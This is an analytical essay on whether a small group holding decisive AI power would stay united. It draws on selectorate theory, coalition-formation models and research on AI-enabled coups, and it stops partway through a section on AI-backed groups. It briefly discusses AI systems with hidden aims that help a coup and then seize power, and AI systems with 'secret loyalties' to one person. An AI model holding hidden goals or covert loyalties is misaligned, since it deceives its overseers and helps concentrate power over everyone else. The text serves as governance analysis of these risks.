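# Coalition size and the internal stability of a small group controlling advanced AI

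## What it means for a small group to control advanced AI

Researchers who study AI governance have warned that advanced AI could let a handful of people take and keep control of a country, or of much more than a country. Much of their work concerns how such a group might gain power and how to stop it. Another question is what would happen among the members once they were in power. They might stay united, turn on one another until one person was left, or fall out so badly that the people they had shut out regained power.

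*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by the governance researchers Stead and Hobbs, describes a situation in which AI gives "a single actor or small group of actors" enough power to severely disempower most people, under an order that sustains itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest. No such group has existed. Stead and Hobbs aim to classify the risks to everyone else, and whether one person rules or nine matters little for that purpose, though it matters a great deal to the rulers themselves.

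*Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a fictional example in which the US government puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. One company, Apex AI, holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers.

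Suppose the nine also had *decisive AI power*, meaning control of AI systems strong enough that no outside party could resist the people who command them. They would then be a *ruling group*, the people who jointly hold such power. Each of the nine would be an *insider*, and everyone else would be an *outsider*, including the country's president, whose proposal to block an Apex merger quietly fails in the story.

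### Why rulers have needed many people

Every ruler so far has needed help from people who can withhold some of it. Soldiers, police, and the officials who collect taxes and issue licenses carry out the ruler's orders, and the workforce produces the output that pays for them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how humans might lose influence to AI by small steps, describes two ways in which security forces restrain a government. First, they could overthrow it or stand aside while others did, so it cannot antagonise them too much or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from. Second, a whole organisation, or one person in it, can refuse an order.

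In a recent example, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission. According to GIGA, a German research institute, a delay in mobilising the military gave lawmakers time to enter the assembly building, where 190 of them voted unanimously to repeal the declaration. Yoon withdrew it six hours after making it. Won writes in *Testing Democratic Resilience* (2025) that soldiers and police carried out the illegal orders half-heartedly and that some resisted. The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers at the election commission who believed their orders were illegal stalled by busying themselves with trivial things, although a commander had allegedly beaten a major who objected and forced him onto a bus.

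Refusal was far from universal, and lawmakers and citizens also helped stop the plan by barricading the entrances. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection, and both sides have appealed (Just Security, *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*). That September the Seoul Central District Court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending the troops and organising arrest teams (The Korea Times, *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). So several senior commanders did as Yoon asked. The plan ran into trouble lower in the ranks, where it depended on many people, and disobedience by lower-ranking soldiers played a crucial part in its failure, according to The Diplomat (2025).

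Officials and workers have quieter kinds of leverage. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials use their own judgement when they apply even rigid laws, and that even tax collection rests largely on voluntary compliance. Organised workers can exert more pressure. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* cites the political scientist Eva Bellin on why Tunisia moved to democracy and Egypt did not after the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in 2010. She argues that this was partly because Tunisia had a strong, independent General Labour Union that pressed the new regime to democratise.

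"Rentier states", which Kulveit and colleagues cite, provide some evidence of what happens when a ruler needs the population less. These states live on oil or similar income rather than on taxes. Their citizens take less part in politics, and the state can buy the loyalty of elites and the military. The comparison with a group controlling advanced AI is only partial, though, because a rentier ruler still has to pay human soldiers.

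### The argument that AI removes the need

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the case at length in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The argument is roughly as follows.

1. Today force, administration and production each require many people. That spreads power through society, even under a dictator.

2. AI systems that surpass the best human experts, together with robots, could do those people's jobs. If such systems matched the efficiency of the human brain, Forethought estimates, an AI company could run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Each would work 8,760 hours a year, against about 1,800 for an American worker.

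3. Armies, governments and companies will feel pressure to make the switch, for fear of rivals who switch first. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI officials, if their masters can control them, form no independent power bases and do not defy authority out of personal conviction. Some rulers would find that attractive.

4. A leader has to earn a human follower's allegiance and go on earning it. With an AI system, the people who decide how to train it can decide whom it obeys.

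5. The leader therefore needs fewer people, and in the extreme none. A coup leader who began with human backers could later replace "all humans, including their closest allies" with loyal machines.

In selectorate theory, a branch of political science, a leader's "winning coalition" is the smallest set of supporters the leader needs. The claim is that AI could shrink this coalition towards one person.

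Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in armies and governments, rather than be slavishly loyal by default, but it worries that this pressure may not be enough. In one of its scenarios, a military buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. The argument doesn't depend on a fully automated army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening.

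The same reasoning appears elsewhere. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million, all of whom must think their work is at least acceptable. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that dictators depend on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them, and that obedient drones and robots would end this dependence. But these writers move in overlapping circles, draw on one another's work, and have no actual case to point to, so their agreement should count for less than independent findings would.

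Stead and Hobbs distinguish between two ways people could lose leverage. They use "human redundancy" for ordinary people's loss of leverage as workers, soldiers and cooperating citizens, which would make a ruling group safer from outsiders. "Unitary leadership" is the loss of leverage by the ruling coalition itself (generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials in a state, or the board and top executives in a company), and it would make the coalition's members less safe from each other.

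One doubt is how much AI can do for a ruler in practice. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that surveillance systems cannot escape a trade-off between missing real opponents and accusing innocent people. If a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, it will catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people, whom the state must either ignore or send humans to investigate. The paper also cites Iran in January 2026, where street cameras did not stop millions from protesting. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

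Iran is good evidence that a government with AI surveillance still needed people willing to shoot, but weaker evidence about a government whose robots could do the shooting. An insider who wants to watch eight colleagues also faces a much easier numerical problem than a state watching a million strangers. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well on people the authorities have already identified.

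Hardware is a more immediate obstacle to replacing soldiers with robots. An analyst cited by Vision of Humanity expects most military robots to scout, clear mines and carry supplies rather than fight. China also makes 90 to 98 per cent of the permanent magnets in drone motors and actuators. A group that no longer used soldiers might therefore still depend on foreign factories, at least until it controlled or replaced them.

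*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because machines can only simulate being motivated by loyalty and sacrifice, and autonomous agents may break the law or undermine the regime they serve. If so, a ruler who replaces unreliable people with AI would still depend on unreliable agents. Forethought also considers it possible that AI systems with hidden aims could help with a coup and later seize power themselves. No human group would then hold decisive AI power, so the question of its unity would hardly arise. What follows therefore assumes that AI systems obey some person or group.

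The number of people in control also matters. Advanced AI could remove a group's need for followers, but its members might still need one another. Forethought suggests that large forces of autonomous weapons should act only on orders that several people have approved. Each approver would then remain necessary, however few soldiers are left. If the weapons obey only one member, that member may not need the others.

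### Three meanings of "fragile"

The council of nine starts as a *collective leadership*, in which several people rule and none can remove the others at will. If six members then strip the three Apex executives of their seats and their access to the machines, that is a *purge*, the removal of insiders by other insiders, whether through dismissal, imprisonment or death. If the chair later acquires AI systems that only he controls, and the remaining members can no longer constrain him, collective leadership has given way to *personal rule*, even if the council still meets.

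A *coup* is an illegal seizure of executive power by people inside the state apparatus. For instance, eight senior Soviet officials declared themselves in charge of the country in August 1991, but their committee collapsed after three days.

Many of these events stem from a *commitment problem*, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because nothing will force it to keep that promise later. The Apex executives might offer to hand over the council's security systems in return for a guarantee of their seats. After the handover, only goodwill or habit would hold the other six to the bargain. Because the executives can foresee this, they may refuse to hand anything over or decide to act first.

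People who call narrow rule fragile may mean different outcomes. The group may shrink through purges, for example from nine members to five and perhaps to one. It may split into hostile factions, each with a share of the machines and some hope of defeating the others. Or it may lose power to a popular movement, a foreign state or a restored constitutional government.

A group can purge most of its founders while its regime stays secure, and the survivors may even benefit. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) formally models why members of an autocrat's coalition permit purges of their own ranks. Members are ordinarily surer of their place under the current ruler than of a place after a coup, so the ruler can keep their loyalty by giving them little. A purge narrows that gap by making their current place less certain, so the ruler has to give the survivors more to keep them loyal.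 The model assumes a ruler who still needs supporters, and the survivors' gain would presumably disappear if the ruler stopped needing them.

A strong regime can still purge its own members, so a purge gives outsiders little reason to hope that the regime will fall, and the regime's strength gives insiders little reason to feel safe.

### The claims and the evidence

Three claims about such groups need separate tests:

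- Narrow ruling groups are fragile.
- A practice of excluding outsiders tends to turn on members.
- Broad inclusion protects the group's own members.

The first claim could be right about purges and wrong about loss of power. The second depends on the assumption that whatever keeps outsiders out, whether a habit of mind or a set of tools, will eventually be used against an insider. But a hard boundary may instead hold a group together. The third is based on self-interest, since an insider who is forced out becomes an outsider and will then want whatever rights outsiders have. It could hold even if narrow groups are fairly durable, because an insider might reasonably fear a small risk of losing everything.

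There are several kinds of evidence. Formal models show what follows from assumptions about who can remove whom. Data on past regimes show how often leaders fell and who brought them down. In laboratory experiments, volunteers form coalitions and expel one another, though for small stakes. Other evidence comes from historical cases of collective leaderships and oligarchies, and from schisms in small ideological groups. AI companies are closer to the subject, since their executives are among the people who might one day form a ruling group. Analysis of who could give the AI orders is the most directly relevant, but there are no outcomes to study yet.

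All the evidence on how small ruling groups fare comes from rulers who needed other people. A dictator who dismissed a general had to consider how the general's officers would react, and a junta needed workers to keep the power stations running. A group with decisive AI power would probably be less likely than these rulers to fall to outsiders. One member might well find it easier to remove another, however, because threatened insiders in the past could often call on their own followers. History should be a better guide to conflicts caused by members' fear of each other, since that fear does not depend on having a human army.

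## Selectorate theory: how coalition size affects loyalty

A leader who needs supporters has to keep them from backing someone else. Selectorate theory tries to work out how much the leader must give them to keep them loyal, and therefore how much a supporter can demand. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, James Morrow, Randolph Siverson and Alastair Smith set out the model in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) and developed it in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

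Selectorate theory describes every political system by two numbers, S and W. S is how many people belong to the selectorate, meaning everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and could become one of her essential supporters. W is how many of them she needs on her side to stay in power, and those supporters are her winning coalition. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few dozen generals and officials.

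The leader can spend her revenue R on public goods, such as national defence or the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to people she chooses. She keeps whatever she doesn't spend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine $1,000 that could buy a public good worth $20 to each citizen. A leader with ten supporters can instead give each of them $100, which they will prefer. If she has a hundred supporters, each would get only $10, so they will prefer the public good. A leader with a small coalition therefore rewards it mostly with private goods.

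In each round of the model, a challenger tries to win over some of the leader's supporters. He can offer to spend the entire revenue on his backers for one round, but he can't credibly promise to keep them afterwards. Once in office he will choose the people he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they are, so a supporter who helps him has only a W/S chance of a place in his lasting coalition.

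This ratio is the *loyalty norm*. When it is low, a defector will probably get nothing after the first round of rewards, so supporters stay loyal even for small rewards. A low ratio also means that many other people could replace a supporter.

### What loyalty costs

A simplified version with private goods only shows how much the ratio matters. Let v be a supporter's yearly pay. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of a dollar next year, so that d = 0.9 means 90 cents. A supporter who stays receives v every year, which is worth v/(1 − d) in total. One who defects receives an equal share of the whole revenue, R/W, for one year and then has a W/S chance of receiving v every year after that. Staying is at least as good if

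v/(1 − d) ≥ R/W + (d/(1 − d)) × (W/S) × v

and the smallest payment that satisfies this is

v = (R/W) / (1 + (d/(1 − d)) × (1 − W/S)).

With d = 0.9 and W = 10, if S is 1,000, the denominator is 9.91 and the leader can keep each supporter loyal with about 10 per cent of R/W. If S is 12, the denominator falls to 2.5 and the required share rises to 40 per cent. If S is 10, the share is 100 per cent and the leader keeps nothing, because a challenger would have to keep the same ten people and these supporters would risk nothing by defecting.

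A leader can pay patient supporters less to stay loyal. When S is 1,000, each supporter costs about 50 per cent of R/W if d is 0.5 and about 1 per cent if d is 0.99. A regime that no outsider could overthrow might well raise d, because its members would have more reason to count on future payments.

The formula follows exactly from the 2002 model if supporters value money in proportion to its amount, there are no public goods, and personal liking has a negligible effect. But that part of the model applies only when W is at most (S + 1)/2. The case with S = 1,000 meets this condition, but the cases with 12 and 10 don't.

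Above that limit, the rules for removing a leader start to matter. In the 2002 model, a challenger must both cut the leader's support below W and assemble W supporters of his own. If S is 12 and W is 10, the challenger can't find ten supporters once three people refuse him, so the leader needs to pay only three. The table compares this rule with one under which the leader loses power if any one supporter leaves.

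| S (with W = 10, d = 0.9) | If losing any one supporter is fatal | Under the 2002 rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 people at 10% of R/W each | the same |
| 20 | 10 people at 18% each | the same |
| 12 | 10 people at 40% each | 3 people at 13% each |
| 10 | 10 people at 100% each | 1 person at 11% |

*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* states the stricter rule, under which the leader falls if any member of her coalition prefers the challenger's offer. Under this rule, ten irreplaceable members each have a veto and can claim everything. Under the 2002 rules the same ten are weak, because one member loyal to the leader can block the other nine.

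A small group whose members nobody can replace may differ greatly from one whose members could be replaced from a pool of a thousand candidates, but only if each member can stop the leader from ruling. Commanding the only loyal regiment gives a member that power, but merely having a vote on the next leader doesn't.

### Early supporters are most at risk

The original model assumes that a new leader learns at once whom she likes. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, January 2026) makes this learning gradual. A leader on her way to power takes help from anyone who offers it. Once in power, she tells all her supporters that she trusts them, and they all try to please her, so she needs time to learn whom she would rather do without. In each period she identifies some of the people she dislikes or distrusts and replaces them.

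Suppose a new leader will turn out to like half of her original supporters, and each year she has a 30 per cent chance of identifying each of the others. By the model's formula, an original supporter has a 15 per cent chance of losing his place in the first year. If he survives to the sixth year, his risk that year is about 4 per cent, and by the eleventh it is below 1 per cent. The leader has to pay well at first because her supporters know they may not last, but she can pay the survivors less as they grow more secure.

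Melnick and colleagues give the example of Fidel Castro, who appointed 21 ministers in 1959. Two were out of office by the end of that year, and he replaced four more in 1960.

Their statistical test covered 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. Total rewards to supporters and the public fell by about 13 per cent of a standard deviation between a leader's first and tenth years. Moving from a fairly small to a fairly large coalition had a much bigger effect, about one standard deviation. When the researchers compared each leader only with his or her own earlier years, most of the effects were in the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. The learning story predicts the decline in rewards, but the test didn't examine purges, so it isn't direct evidence that early supporters lose their places.

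How quickly a leader learns about the group's members would matter a good deal to a new ruling group. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that researchers are already testing AI for lie detection. If a leader could spot 90 per cent of the people she distrusted each year, the risk in the example would be 45 per cent in the first year, 8 per cent in the second and under 1 per cent in the third. Accurate lie detection could therefore make the first year far more dangerous and later years safer, at least for people the leader really likes.

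### The coalition size that serves members worst

A supporter's pay can fall and then rise as the coalition grows. In the fictional council of nine, the chair is the leader and the other eight members are the selectorate. If losing any essential member brings the chair down and d = 0.9, a chair who needs one ally must pay that ally about 11 per cent of the revenue. A chair who needs four must pay each about 4.5 per cent, and a chair who needs all eight must pay each 12.5 per cent, which leaves the chair with nothing.

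The four allies could gain from a purge if each expected to survive it, or from a rule that made all eight members indispensable. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) make a similar point about whole countries in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*. They argue that members of mid-sized coalitions fare worst and may support either purging the coalition or opening it to more people.

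*Coups* (2025), by the same two researchers, concludes that a coup is likely when W is near the size that serves its members worst, which they place among small or intermediate coalitions. Their 2022 paper offers some statistical support. The estimated yearly risk of a coup in 162 countries peaked a little below the middle of a 0-to-1 scale of coalition size. Where the estimated risk was high, leaders of mid-sized coalitions tended to shrink them.

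Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model was poor at predicting the coups themselves. They expected this, because a leader who sees a coup coming will usually act to prevent it. This explanation is plausible, but it also makes the theory harder to prove wrong.

Coalition members may also try to remove the leader before she removes them. Smith, in *Three Roads to a Coup*, finds that coups are more likely when leaders pay their supporters unusually badly or unusually well. In his model, very generous pay is a sign that the leader will soon try to shrink the coalition, so its members act first.

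If a low W/S makes supporters loyal, then among regimes with small coalitions, the smallest should have the fewest coups. *Overthrowing the "Loyalty Norm"* (Marcum and Brown, 2016) argues the opposite, because a smaller group can coordinate against its leader more easily. Data on coup attempts and successes from 1950 to 1999 supported this argument. It seems more relevant than the loyalty argument to a ruling group of nine, who can all meet in one room.

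### Disputes over the evidence

The best-known criticism of the theory's evidence concerns the statistical method used to separate the effects of W from those of democracy. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, and the measures of W and democracy have a correlation of about 0.8. The 2003 book tried to show that W had effects of its own, but its equations included only the part of democracy that W and S could not predict, rather than democracy itself.

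Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this method attributes to coalition size (W) any effect it shares with democracy, exactly as leaving democracy out of the tests would. They re-ran the tests with democracy included. Of 70 published results for coalition size, 33 lost statistical significance or became significant in the opposite direction, and the original method had exaggerated the effect in 64. *The Logic of Political Survival* had linked the largest coalitions to nearly 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times the corrected estimate. It had also found that larger coalitions go with higher government spending, but the new tests found the opposite.

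In private correspondence that Clarke and Stone report, Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues defended their method by arguing that democracy is itself a product of W, so an ordinary regression would confuse the two. Clarke and Stone replied that ordinary regression handles this case correctly unless the errors in the equation for democracy are correlated with those in the equation for the outcome, and that the alternative method would not help even then. Their reply seems right, and it weakens the claim that coalition size explains what democracies do for their citizens. It has little bearing on the loyalty condition, because the tests measured outcomes such as literacy and public spending rather than whether supporters stay loyal.

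The old measure of W was also crude, with only five possible values. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced it with a continuous measure that averages four expert ratings: the independence of the body that runs elections, the independence of opposition parties, the barriers parties face, and whether a family, army or ruling party controls the succession. Across 30 measures of government policy, the new indicator generally fitted the data better than eight common measures of regime type, even among non-democracies.

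Clarke and Stone asked whether W matters once democracy is in the same equation, and showing that W fits better than a rival measure doesn't settle that. The indicator is also a problem for studying small ruling groups, because none of its four ratings counts people, so a junta of five and a politburo of 25 could receive the same score. Studies that use it can compare narrow regimes with broad ones, but they provide very little evidence about whether nine rulers are safer together than three.

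### When AI can take a supporter's place

Writers who expect AI to shrink a leader's coalition have mostly used the theory's terms but not its model. The formula helps show what the remaining members could expect.

If W falls to one, the leader needs only a single engineer to keep the AI systems running. If any of eight engineers could do the job, the one who holds it can demand about 11 per cent of the revenue. If nobody else could do it, S is also one and the engineer can demand all of it. At that point the engineer might prefer to rule, but that isn't possible in the model. Shrinking the coalition therefore doesn't always weaken the people who remain, because their position depends on how hard they are to replace.

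*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a related result with a different model, in which people bargain with AI systems and have less power if they can stand in for one another. A small elite that controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain, keeps its leverage until the AI is nearly independent. If the same holds when people bargain with a ruler who commands the AI, an insider who controls the chip supply should stay valuable longer than a general whose soldiers the ruler can replace with robots.

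AI could weaken supporters without eliminating their positions. If AI tools let many more people do a minister's job, S grows while W stays the same. In the stricter version of the earlier example, raising S from 12 to 1,000 cuts each supporter's pay from 40 to 10 per cent of R/W.

These savings depend on supporters trusting the leader to keep them. The simplified formula assumes that they do, but people who expect machines to replace them have no reason to. Let p be the chance that the leader keeps a supporter after this year, and suppose that anyone she keeps stays for good. The term (1 − W/S) in the formula then becomes (p − W/S). With W = 10 and S = 1,000, the payment needed to keep a supporter loyal is 10 per cent of R/W when p is 1, about 18 per cent when p is one half, and 100 per cent when p is one in a hundred. If p is any lower, the leader can't match the challenger's offer.

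A leader may therefore be in most danger shortly before the machines are ready, when she still needs her supporters but they can see that she soon won't. They would have both the motive that Smith describes for a pre-emptive coup and the means to carry it out. A leader who understood this would hide her plans or promise her supporters permanent places, though the commitment problem would make that promise hard to believe.

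*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI might allow people to make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. A leader who could bind herself this way would give her supporters less reason to strike first. But a challenger could use the same technology to guarantee everyone who helped him a place in his coalition. The leader's supporters would then no longer face the risk of exclusion that keeps them loyal, and she would have to give each of them the full R/W. Which effect would dominate probably depends on who got the technology first.

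If W reaches zero, the theory no longer applies, because the leader has no essential supporters to reward and a challenger has nobody to win over. The challenger would have to take control of the machines themselves, whereas in the model he competes for supporters under the existing rules. Members also cannot lock out or kill one another in this model, though they can in others.

Full automation does not necessarily reduce W to zero. If the AI systems require five people to approve each order, W is five, and what those five can demand depends on who appoints them. If the ruler can choose new approvers from a thousand officials, he or she can easily replace any of the five and needs to offer them little. Their positions are much safer if the systems accept approval only from those five and the ruler cannot change the list.

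## Models in which members of a ruling group can remove each other

Members of a ruling group could expel or kill one another, which the supporters in selectorate theory cannot do. In *Autocracy* (1987), the economist Gordon Tullock argued that a junta, a committee of officers who have seized power together, tends to shrink until one man rules. This might happen because a majority of the junta can expel the minority and divide what the minority had, and then a majority of those who remain can do the same.

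If nine people jointly held decisive AI power and nothing stopped them from removing each other, eight would eventually lose it. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) describe a possible check on these removals in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*. In their model, published in its final form in 2008, anyone who considers joining a plot also considers whom the plotters would remove next.

### Who would be next

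Each member has a certain amount of power, which could represent soldiers, money or computing, and everyone knows how much everyone else has. A subgroup can expel the rest if it has more than half of the group's total power. Expelled members get nothing and have no further say. The survivors can then expel some of their own members under the same rule. When the expulsions stop, the remaining members divide the country's wealth in proportion to their power. Each member therefore wants few and weak colleagues, as long as she is not expelled herself.

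No member can commit to stopping after one purge, so a member will join a purge only if she would be safe in the smaller group that results.

A ruling group is a *self-enforcing coalition* if no subgroup is both able and willing to remove the rest. Whether a subgroup is able to is a matter of adding up its power. Whether it is willing to depends on whether it would itself be self-enforcing afterwards, so the definition has to build up from the smallest groups:

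- One person alone is always self-enforcing.
- A larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it is both self-enforcing and strong enough to expel the others.

If Ana has a power of 3 and Ben has 4, Ben has more than half of their total power, so he expels Ana. One member of any pair can do this to the other unless their power is exactly equal.

If Carl, who has 5, joins them, the total is 12, so nobody can win alone, but any two can expel the third. If Ana and Ben expelled Carl, Ana's share of the wealth would rise from 25 to 43 per cent, but Ben would then expel her, so she would refuse to join him. She would refuse Carl for the same reason, and so would Ben. Every possible plot needs a weaker partner who would be expelled next, so no plot forms and all three keep their places. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones.

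Suppose a fourth member, Dana, has 7.5. She is the strongest of the four, but Ana, Ben and Carl expel her because they have 12 between them and would be safe with one another without her. Dana could also form a safe trio with Carl and either Ana or Ben, but she would take a larger share than the person she replaced, so the other three do better without her.

Tullock's conclusion does hold for members who look only one step ahead. Ana and Ben would expel Carl to get larger shares, and Ben would then expel Ana. Short-sighted members would keep expelling each other until one person ruled, because in any group of three or more the others can outvote the weakest member, and in a pair the stronger can expel the weaker.

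In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, a survey of research on dictatorships, Egorov and Sonin (2026) treat the model as an extreme case because nobody in it can commit to anything. They use it to explain regimes in which rival factions keep one another in check without a dominant leader. As evidence, they cite findings that ruling coalitions in Africa are relatively large and represent ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. These findings fit the model but support it only weakly, because a leader who feared rebellion would also have reason to include many ethnic groups.

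### When more power is a disadvantage

Suppose a newcomer joins Ana, Ben and Carl, whose powers are still 3, 4 and 5. By the model's rules, the result depends on the newcomer's power as follows.

| Newcomer's power | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Ana, Ben and Carl expel the newcomer |
| Between 1 and 5 | Ana, Ben and the newcomer expel Carl |
| Between 5 and 12 | Ana, Ben and Carl expel the newcomer |
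| Above 12 | The newcomer expels everyone else |

A newcomer with a power between 1 and 5 is useful to Ana and Ben because the newcomer would take a smaller share than Carl does. A newcomer with a power of only 0.5 is too weak to help. If the three of them expelled Carl, Ben's power of 4 would exceed the combined 3.5 of Ana and the newcomer, so Ana would refuse to take part.

Dana would therefore be better off with a power of 4.5 than with 7.5. She would keep her place and receive 39 per cent of the wealth, and Carl would be expelled instead. But she would have to give up the rest of her power visibly and permanently, for example by destroying some of her computing hardware. If her colleagues suspected that she had only hidden it, they would have the same reason to expel her as before.

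The same logic may apply when a group picks its leader. Egorov and Sonin cite an argument that oligarchs who want someone to keep order among them will more often choose a weak dictator, because they fear a strong one would take their property.

A member who wants to rule alone has to get from below 5 to above 12 without being between the two when the others act. A member whose AI systems were improving quickly would therefore have a reason to hide the improvement until it was large enough. Other members who understood this would want to inspect those systems, and might treat a refusal as evidence of a plot.

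The table also shows that, except in exact ties, adding a fourth person to the trio causes someone to lose a place, however much power the newcomer has. If the trio loses a member, the stronger of the remaining two expels the weaker. A group's stability can therefore depend on keeping exactly its present members.

Egorov and Sonin give a larger example in which five members, with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, all stay. The strongest has just under half the total power of 42, so the other four could expel him together. But the member with 10 would be expelled next, so he won't join them, and the other three are too weak to do it without his help. Nobody will help the strongest member expel a colleague either, because he would then have more power than all the remaining members combined.

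If the strongest member dies, the three weakest expel the one with 10. Egorov and Sonin compare this to the fall of Stalin's security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, after Stalin's death. If any of the other four dies, the strongest member gains sole power, because his three remaining colleagues have at most 19 between them. He therefore has a motive for murder even though he can't win a vote while all five are alive, and each colleague has a reason to protect the others' lives, including the weakest member's.

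### Group size and voting rules

When members are almost equal in power, with differences just large enough to break ties, the only self-enforcing groups under majority rule have 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on members, each size being twice the previous one plus one. A group of three is stable because if two members expelled the third, the stronger of the two could then expel the other. In a group of four, five or six, some three members can expel the rest and remain stable afterwards. In a group of seven, three members are too few to win, and four, five or six would not be stable after expelling the others, so nobody is expelled. Seven is therefore the next stable size to which a larger group can shrink.

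The fictional council of nine would therefore lose two members. Seven could expel the other two and feel secure, and they would choose the two strongest because that would leave the most wealth to share. The purge described earlier, in which six members strip three Apex executives of their seats, would fail if everyone looked ahead, because three of the six could then expel the other three. The likely losers would refuse to join the first purge, and without them it would have no majority.

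If each member has exactly one vote, the safe sizes become 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Egorov and Sonin explain that two people with one vote each can't outvote one another, so any two members of a trio can safely expel the third. In a group of four, two votes aren't a majority, and if three members expelled the fourth, one of those three would soon be expelled too. By this rule the council of nine would expel one member and stop at eight.

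A small change in how ties work thus makes a group of three unsafe and a group of four safe, so designing a real council around either list of safe sizes would be unwise. The more useful result is that the danger to a member depends on whether a smaller group that excludes her would be secure.

A stricter voting rule can make a member less safe, even though it makes expulsion harder. In the example of Ana, Ben and Carl, suppose an expulsion now needs more than two-thirds of the group's power. Ben and Carl have 75 per cent between them, so they can still expel Ana. Under majority rule, Ben would have refused, because Carl has 56 per cent of the pair's power and would have expelled him next. Under the two-thirds rule, 56 per cent isn't enough, so Ben can safely join Carl in expelling Ana.

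The stricter rule protects the plotters from one another as well as protecting their victim. Ana would be safe if the threshold were 75 per cent or higher, because no pair could then expel the third member. A group that wanted to protect its members by requiring large majorities would need to consider every smaller group that could form, and do so again whenever someone's power changed.

### When power grows over time

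In all these examples, members' powers stay fixed. Egorov and Sonin instead model a group in which leading increases a faction's power. Three factions start with powers of 3, 4 and 5. Carl's faction, the strongest, leads and gains one unit in each period. After two periods it has 7, as much as the other two together. One more unit would let it expel them, so they replace the leader then. They choose the weakest faction to lead next because it will take the longest to become a threat, and everyone loses something in each replacement.

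Rivals who don't trust each other at all can take turns this way, as long as they see the leader's power growing and can act in time. If one term in office added more than 6 units, even Ana's faction, starting from 3, would end its first term outweighing the other two. Rotation would then be useless, because whoever led first could rule alone. For a group that relied on AI, whether rotation worked would depend largely on how much the leader's systems could improve between one chance to replace the leader and the next.

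Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, studies what happens when everyone can build up power. The players may be individuals or whole social groups. In each period they decide how much to invest in power, which otherwise decays, and then compete for a prize such as public money or natural resources. Player i, who has power xᵢ, wins with probability

Pᵢ = e^(λxᵢ) / (e^(λx₁) + … + e^(λx_N))

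where N is the number of players and λ measures how far power decides the outcome. If λ is 4, for instance, a player who is half a unit ahead of a single rival wins 88 per cent of the time.

A player's chance of winning, P, rises with its power at a rate of λP(1 − P). The rate is highest, at λ/4, when two rivals are equal and each has P = 1/2. Both then have a strong reason to keep building power, and neither gets ahead. If one of them wins 95 per cent of the time, the rate is less than λ/20, and the weaker player may decide that its power isn't worth maintaining and let it decay.

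The outcome therefore depends heavily on where the players start. If they start close together, they may all climb to the maximum and remain equal. If one player has a clear lead, that player tends to become a dictator. If a few players start close together and well ahead of the rest, they push one another upwards and become an oligarchy while the others give up.

Equality at the maximum also depends on the number of players. Each of N equal players wins with probability 1/N, and equality lasts only if λ(N − 1)/N² is greater than the marginal cost of keeping power at that level. In one of Papazyan's simulations, λ is 4 and that cost is 0.3, so 12 players could stay equal but 13 could not. With 13, each player's chance of winning would be too small to justify keeping that much power. The exact threshold means little outside the simulation, but the model suggests that equality is harder to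 maintain in a larger ruling group.

The players in Papazyan's model care only about the present period. If they were extremely patient, the only stable outcome would be for everyone to have the maximum power, because the sacrifices needed to get there are temporary and the benefit lasts forever. Insiders who expected AI to keep them in power indefinitely might well be that patient. But this result requires a maximum that everyone can eventually reach, and nobody knows whether AI-based power has one.

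Two features of the model probably bias its results in opposite directions. Players can't form coalitions, which Papazyan leaves for future work, so weaker players can't unite against a leader as Ana and Ben do against Carl. This makes it too easy for a leader to pull away. But building power quickly takes disproportionately more resources than building it slowly, which helps rivals keep up. If AI systems speed up the research that improves them, whoever is ahead might find further growth easier, and the model would then understate the danger of a leader pulling away.

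### Does the logic apply to a group backed by AI?

**Knowledge of each other's power.** Ana refuses to plot with Ben because she knows that he is stronger. If each believed they were the stronger one, they would agree to expel Carl. Members of an AI-backed group may find it hard to compare their systems, whereas generals can count regiments. They may also be unable to tell whether a system has a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person's interests against its declared instructions, so a member everyone rates at 5 might already have more power than all the others combined.

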